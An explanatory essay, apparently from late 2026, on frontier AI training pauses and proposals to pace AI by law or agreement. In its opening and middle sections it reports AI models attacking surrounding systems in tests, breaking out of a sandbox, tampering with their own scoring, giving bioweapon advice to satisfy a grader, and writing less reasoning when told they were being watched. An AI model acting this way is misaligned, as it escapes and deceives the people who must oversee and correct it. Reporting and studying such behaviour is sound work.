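OpenAI says it improved the scoring used in training to discourage unsafe behaviour, and trained its models to be more honest about what they had done. To measure the result, it gave models very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where they could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

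The UK AI Security Institute's simulation, described above, ranked the same two models in the opposite order, with Astra far more likely to attack without being asked. The institute tested an early version of Astra, and OpenAI may have improved the model before release. But OpenAI had based its own test on the July attack, the failure it had just worked to prevent, so a perfect score on it may be weak evidence of how a model behaves in other situations. OpenAI also had not found a method that worked dependably on the next version, GPT-6.1, which it shelved in September.

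Anthropic made more progress in explaining what goes wrong. Its preliminary investigation found two faults in Claude's behaviour. Claude seems to have kept believing that its surroundings were simulated despite evidence to the contrary, and it was willing to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that flawed training environments were partly responsible, since a model that earns rewards by cheating may learn to pursue a high score by any means.

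To test this, its researchers trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, the model broke out of its isolated computer and attacked other systems. It also tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The original version of the model and several of Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

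The experiment shows that faulty environments can produce dangerous behaviour, but not that they caused the summer's incidents. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment. Still, the result gives engineers something specific to fix and makes the April freeze look more valuable than it did at the time. Removing faulty environments probably did more for alignment than anything the company did during the better-known summer pause. Some faults still got through, partly because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings from the automated checks.

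A few weeks are enough to close a network connection or install a monitor, so the extra time was useful for containment. Understanding why models misbehave takes longer, and six weeks is only 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei thinks could make a big difference.

Safety work also needs people who know the subject. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI was shifting resources towards safety. But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company had recently lost its head of safety systems, its former head of mission alignment, a former leader of its safety teams and its head of ethics. New staff and more computing power can replace only part of their experience.

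### How much the delays cost

OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei calls a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic leads its nearest rival by three months, six weeks is about half of that lead.

The delays disrupted OpenAI's product schedule less than its statement might suggest. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted the large run. Astra came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The two broader halts lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI did lose some ground to Anthropic, which launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into the September halt. Shelving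 GPT-6.1 probably hurt OpenAI more, because customers would otherwise have had a new model in October.

Monitoring may delay research as much as the halts did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires about a fifth as much computing power as the models being monitored. If half of the company's research computing went to monitored models, Greenblatt's rule, described earlier, implies that research would be about 4% slower. This would amount to losing about 15 days a year, and the loss would continue long after the pauses.

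The effect of Anthropic's six-week delay is harder to estimate, because a delay in pretraining affects products only months later. Researchers can improve their methods while they wait, and the chips that would have trained the model can serve customers or run experiments, so Anthropic may recover part of the lost time. It also released new Fable and Mythos models in the same month that it delayed training their successor.

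The delay is also small compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. If METR is right that the company has been improving its models about twice as fast as before, it could stop completely for six weeks and still make as much progress in a year as it used to make in about 92 weeks. The delay may be a real sacrifice in a close race, however.

### Suspicions about motive

EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, lists several ways a slowdown could benefit the leading companies. It might put off stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. Expensive safety standards could keep smaller competitors from catching up. The companies could also focus on recouping their spending, and a pause would give them a respectable explanation if their models stopped improving.

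The last suspicion fits the evidence poorly. METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up, and OpenAI's own figures show a steep improvement in pretraining during 2026. Amodei is also hard to accuse of trying to avoid regulation altogether, because he wants binding rules for frontier companies and has written that nobody should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

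The worry about smaller competitors is more plausible. A company with OpenAI's revenue can afford a fifth more computing power for monitoring, but a new firm may not be able to. That is a reason to look carefully at who would pay for a safety rule, but it doesn't show that the monitoring is useless.

Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, but argues that its strategy still drives the race. Amodei hopes that rivals will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and says that they copy most readily from whoever is ahead. Staying ahead means building stronger models, which pushes competitors to do the same. Amodei admits this tension, but answers that responsible developers can greatly reduce the risks, and that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

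The promise is hard to rely on, since in February Anthropic withdrew an earlier commitment to pause, and a company with shareholders may be slow to reach such a conclusion. Adler's objection that voluntary slowdowns are ad hoc applies to both companies. He wants industry-wide pacing that others can predict and verify. Anthropic agrees, at least in principle. In its August post, it called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible".

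## Proposals to limit the pace of AI by law or agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to delay their training in 2026, and they can also choose when to resume. Several groups now want limits that would bind every developer, through a law or an agreement between companies or countries. These groups disagree about what should trigger a delay and what should end it, mostly because they disagree about how close AI is to becoming uncontrollable.

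The table compares the main proposals. (The hardwired pause, the least familiar of them, would replace the chips that can train new models with chips that can only run existing ones.)

| Proposal | Trigger | What it delays | Who decides | How they check | What lifts it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Work on superintelligence | Its development | Not specified | Not specified | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
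| Employees' letter, July 2026 | None yet | Nothing yet | The US government, with other countries | Tools still to be developed | Not specified |
| Sanders–Casar bill, September 2026 | The law taking effect | Advanced AI for now, superintelligence for good | A new federal department | Federal monitoring, backed by prison terms | The department's rules, for advanced AI only |
| Hardwired pause, October 2026 | The type of chip | Training of new frontier models | Cooperating governments | Control of chip production | The end of the pause, after perhaps ten years |
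| Hendrycks's pause, November 2026 | The size of the training run | The largest runs | Governments | Not specified | No condition given |
| Amodei's waiting period, November 2026 | A much more capable model | Its use in building successors | Congress, then an agency | Evaluators inside the company | 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |
| Amodei's pacing rule, November 2026 | A capability threshold | Training or deployment | An agency | Government or licensed testers | Matching progress in safety |
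| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | Perplexity and other tests | Progress past each threshold | Developers, and eventually society | Not specified | Proof of sufficient safeguards |

### Banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a six-month pause, followed it in October 2025 with a much shorter statement. Its *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* proposes banning the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates and public figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

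The statement assumes that superintelligence is some way off and that developers can tell it apart from the systems they are building now. If it is decades away or impossible, the ban does very little harm, because it forbids something nobody can do. But if it is close, developers could build it before anyone had a model to test, because they can't predict what a training run will produce.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. It would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had rules and a review process. After that, developers would need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie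 Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Casar said the bill would also immediately halt AI that develops new AI in place of humans, according to the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

The definition could determine whether the ban applies to existing systems or only to future ones. The sponsors' summary covers AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, while their press release covers only AI that exceeds it. Hodak considers today's models AGI, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with talk of an "AGI era". If a court agreed that current models are AGI, the summary's wording might cover products that millions of people use, and the new department would then have to supervise their destruction.

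The temporary pause has a clearer end than the ban, since anyone can check whether the department has published its rules. But opponents of AI could prolong the pause by refusing to fund the department, and a president who disliked the law could end the pause by having the department publish very weak rules.

### Stopping the largest training runs

Dan Hendrycks wants an indefinite pause on the biggest training runs. Constantin (2026), in *Dan Hendrycks calls for a pause on frontier AI*, reported that Hendrycks would exempt narrow models, such as voice models and DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Companies could keep selling access to existing models and would use the pause to make them more secure and help repair critical infrastructure. Hendrycks used to favour narrow technical rules, but says the companies blocked them for years.

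His proposal treats present models as tolerable and the next ones as too dangerous. If present models are already too dangerous, the pause leaves them running, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face. Society would give up years of better models for little safety if the danger is much further off. The pause could also fail to slow progress, because developers have recently made much of their progress through post-training and by using more computing power when models run. A limit on the size of training runs would have to include large reinforcement learning runs to hold back capability for long.

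Hodak objected that enforcing a training ban would take a surveillance state. OpenAI's leaders had already written in May 2023 that stopping superintelligence would need a global surveillance regime and that even this might fail, according to Tiền Phong's *OpenAI kêu gọi kìm hãm trí tuệ nhân tạo*.

The most detailed reply is the hardwired pause, which more than two dozen researchers proposed in October 2026. They include the statistician William Fithian, who reanalysed METR's time horizons. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group propose watching factories instead of people. Only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German firm for mirrors. Governments that controlled a few such suppliers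 could stop production of chips suited to training. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which run approved models, and owners would gradually retire their old chips.

The researchers concede that a cheat with one computer would escape notice, but training a model well beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. This is a good reply to Hodak for the first few years. After that, its strength depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Astra took more than 100,000 chips. If better methods halved that number every year, a similar model would take about 100 chips after ten years, and inspectors would have to look for a much smaller set of chips. If they halved it every two years, the model would take about 3,000.

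The hardwired pause also can't begin quickly, because someone would first have to retire the existing chips, which can still train models. It is therefore a better fit for people who expect the danger to last a decade than for people who expect AI to take over AI research in 2027.

A pause with no end date might never end, as critics of the 2023 letter warned. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this very unlikely, because people who believe AI will be wonderful won't forget about it. She compares the worry to that of a man on fire who won't let anyone put him out because he might never get warm again. The comparison is partly right, but it relies on the assumption that AI is already dangerous.

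### Building the brakes first

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the most widely supported proposal inside the companies. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but would not itself delay anything. It now has 1,386 signatures, including those of Amodei, Pachocki and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

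The signatories believe their companies could be close to automating AI research, but the request makes sense even if they are wrong. If progress stalls, governments will have spent some money on inspection methods that nobody needs. If AI is further along than the signatories think, the methods may arrive too late, and the letter sets no deadline. Commenting on the letter, Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, said that pacing works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

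Anthropic had suggested a similar idea in June, a global mechanism to slow or pause AI. It would be loosely modelled on nuclear missile treaties and include a credible way for the leading laboratories to show that they had slowed down. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not consider it a genuine call to slow down. Anthropic has since delayed a training run by six weeks, which is some evidence against his view, though the delay is short.

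### Amodei's five principles

Amodei wants a law that binds only frontier companies, and Diario TI describes its five parts. First, companies would assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents. Second, government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Third, outside evaluators would work inside every company. The fourth part is the waiting period. Fifth, a company could not train or deploy a model past certain capability thresholds unless its safety had improved to match.

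Amodei assumes that AI may soon be able to build its successors, and that developers can make the risks very small by taking more care. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, disputes the second assumption on behalf of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so a domestic law can't provide enough time. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would have research resume as slowly as competition with China allowed.

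Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what to limit. Amodei prefers capability thresholds to caps on computing power, and suggests that a qualified agency set the thresholds, though he gives no values. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. Inspectors can check a cap by counting chips, but it doesn't limit progress that comes from better methods. A threshold covers progress from any source, but only if testers can recognise a dangerous model. Two of Lifland's colleagues, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, argue that testers can't do so reliably, and fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported.

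On thezvi, Mowshowitz supports the risk assessments but doubts that a law can make them hard to game. He points out that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California law while keeping its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. Amodei partly answers this concern, since embedded evaluators could see whether a company does what its reports claim, but they could not settle whether the practices it describes are good enough.

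Lifland accepts that regulators will make disputed judgments about which models to block. He still wants them to have that power, since the alternative is to let companies weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

### What a 60 to 90 day wait would buy

Under the fourth principle, a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models for an initial 60 to 90 days. An agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The rule would allow AI to help with research but is meant to stop it from building successor after successor before people understand any of them. The issue is no longer remote, since Diario TI reports that OpenAI has already rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High in self-improvement.

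Lifland and his colleagues modelled the effect of several delays. These are medians from very wide ranges.

| Delay | AI that can fully automate AI research | AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later |

The wait affects the second milestone more because it applies again to each new generation. By contrast, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the model, since other research continues. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

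The estimates for the longer wait assume that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". If the agency set the line at a 20% improvement, a company could make five upgrades of 10% each and have a model 61% stronger without ever waiting. The agency could prevent this by comparing each model with the last one that had completed the wait.

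Evaluators would also have to police the exemption for safety work by deciding whether a project served safety or capability. A model that finds errors in training code, for example, makes the next model both safer and more capable.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and would still let progress accelerate dramatically, Common Dreams reported. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the danger, even the longer wait would provide only a small part of that time. But if AI is much further from automating research than he thinks, researchers would lose little by using the previous model for two or three months. Adopting the rule early therefore carries little risk, provided the agency can lengthen the wait.

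### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to cap how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence, and to raise the cap as safety methods and human abilities improve. They argue that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each capability threshold. OpenAI suggests measuring capability with perplexity, the average prediction error discussed earlier, alongside other tests.

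This assumes that AI will approach superintelligence in steps that developers can measure in time to stop. Perplexity is a doubtful guide, since nobody knows which abilities will appear at the next score. If a dangerous ability appeared between two thresholds, the industry's agreement would already have permitted it. OpenAI has not named the other tests, which would have to show how smart a model is "relative to people".

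The condition for passing the first threshold is more promising. OpenAI wants it to focus on monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing, which is already a problem. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), safety testers found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. When the testers told it that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote down much less. They told OpenAI they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. 80,000 Hours campaigns on AI risk, but if its account is right, a strict monitorability rule might have blocked a product that OpenAI now sells.

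Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. The new proposal also gives governments no specific role. Altman called it "a high-level idea" in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI was more specific in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which suggested capping the yearly growth of frontier capability and creating an international authority, similar to the one for nuclear energy, that could inspect systems and require audits.

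### The cost of waiting

The strongest moral argument for continuing is that people will die of diseases that better AI might have helped cure. Bostrom's calculations, described above, give this a lot of weight. 80,000 Hours replies that nobody would switch off existing AI, and that scientists and businesses have barely begun to use it. Hendrycks adds that apart from Google, the frontier companies put few people on healthcare, because coding brings in their revenue. He says some have only one person working on it, or none.

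That reply is a good answer to the claim that a pause would stop medical progress, but a pause could still delay some treatments. A stronger model might find treatments that current models never would, and few researchers can say in advance which ones.

Under the earlier decision rule, a longer delay has to reduce the risk by more to be worthwhile. In that example, each year of waiting lost 1 unit of benefit and the harm to be avoided was 200 units. A five-month delay, the upper estimate for Amodei's wait, would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by about 0.2 percentage points. A ten-year pause would have to cut it by 5 points. Someone who puts the risk at 5% should therefore reject the ten-year pause unless it would remove the danger completely, while someone who puts it at 20% could accept it even if most of the danger remained. They could disagree about the pause even if they agreed about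 everything AI has done so far.

### The race with China

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump has refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A law that delayed full automation of AI research by two months would use up a third of a six-month lead if China carried on. A ten-year pause by America alone would last many times longer than even a 12-month lead.

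Amodei's reply is to slow China as well. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), he would block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cut off remote access to data centres, and protect model weights and research secrets more carefully. New American rules on remote access have already led Nvidia to suspend shipments to Southeast Asia. A longer lead gives American developers time to be careful, so his reply is convincing for a delay of a few months.

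It works less well for anything longer, which would need China's agreement. China dismissed Amodei's September plan as a "Cold War playbook", and the state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. Export controls give America something to bargain with, but they also give China a reason to doubt that safety is the purpose. Amodei asks for China's cooperation while proposing to tighten the controls, and has not explained what China would get in return.

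### Rules that suit the companies

Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules designed for laboratories with many lawyers let the leading companies write them and keep others out. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he also complains that Amodei devotes pages to aligning AI and none to aligning the officials who would control a kill switch. Le Pogam runs a company that might one day fall under such rules, but his concern about officials is reasonable, because a regulator who can block a model can use that power to favour a friend or punish a critic.

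Amodei would exempt smaller companies, require a defined administrative process for blocking a model, and let the states pass stricter laws. Companies that followed the rules would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. These provisions protect small firms reasonably well, but they don't protect a newcomer that reaches the frontier and has to pay for evaluators, tests and audits for the first time.

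A more serious worry is that the companies will support strict rules in essays and weak ones in Congress. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of Amodei's essay. But he notes that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted, an industry draft from October, would have overridden some state laws and stopped the government from blocking dangerous models unless catastrophe was imminent. Amodei now says he will make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing the bill that the essay describes and asking Anthropic whether it supports it, which would test the company's sincerity better than arguing about its motives.

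If Congress does nothing, the companies could agree on limits among themselves, but antitrust law is an obstacle because it exists partly to stop competitors from jointly holding back products. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reported that Amodei has acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. OpenAI's plan is the most exposed to antitrust law because it relies on standards that companies agree on among themselves.

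Governments can remove the antitrust obstacle to pacing AI. Companies that follow a legal limit are not conspiring with each other, and Congress can protect them from antitrust liability when officials supervise their agreements. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act this way to let companies coordinate the supply of medical equipment during the pandemic. Antitrust law is therefore a good reason to involve the government in pacing, rather than to give up on it.

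### Resilience instead of delay

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather strengthen society's defences than restrict development, since rivals will soon have the same capabilities. The record of Claude Mythos Preview partly supports them. Anthropic's partners used the model to find thousands of software flaws, and an open model nearly matched it within months. Money spent on repairing such flaws remains useful whoever wins the AI race and whatever stage AI is at.

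But repairs take time, and slowing frontier AI development would give defenders more of it. Hendrycks wants developers to spend part of his proposed pause patching critical infrastructure, which supporters of resilience also want. Resilience also helps less against a danger that begins inside a laboratory. Better defences make hospitals and banks harder for an escaped system to attack, but they don't help a developer find out whether its next model is trying to escape. The case for relying on resilience alone is strong if AI remains a tool that people misuse, but much weaker if AI systems themselves start attacking.

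### What governments could stop in December 2026

The US federal government relies on cooperation. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that Trump signed an executive order in June setting up a voluntary process for developers to share frontier models with the government before release. In September, he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press described it as an accord to "self-police", and no court can enforce it. Amodei welcomed it but warned that one company backing out could endanger the public.

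Congress has not given any agency the power to license frontier models. The Sanders–Casar bill was unlikely to pass when its sponsors introduced it. Earlier that month, ten House members from both parties had asked their leaders to speed up narrower bills. Hendrycks thinks the November midterm elections have made it easier for politicians to discuss a pause openly.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does not let the state block a model. If OpenAI's annualised revenue is nearly $70 billion, as reported, the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes, so the penalty alone would not stop a valuable release. The emergency shutdown power that California announced in November was only a proposal.

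New York's RAISE Act, which also relies on safety plans and incident reports, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has restricted particular uses of AI, including discriminatory hiring and therapy without a licensed professional, but those restrictions do not cover the training of frontier models.

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, on developers that refuse. These powers could stop a release in Europe, but they would not stop an American company from training a model at home and using it internally.

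No binding international agreement limits the pace of AI. After Trump met Xi in September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a regular dialogue, which Washington calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". After an accident, each side could use the channel to ask whether the other had caused it. Neither government has agreed to delay AI development, and Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* reports that both have so far refused to slow AI through regulation.
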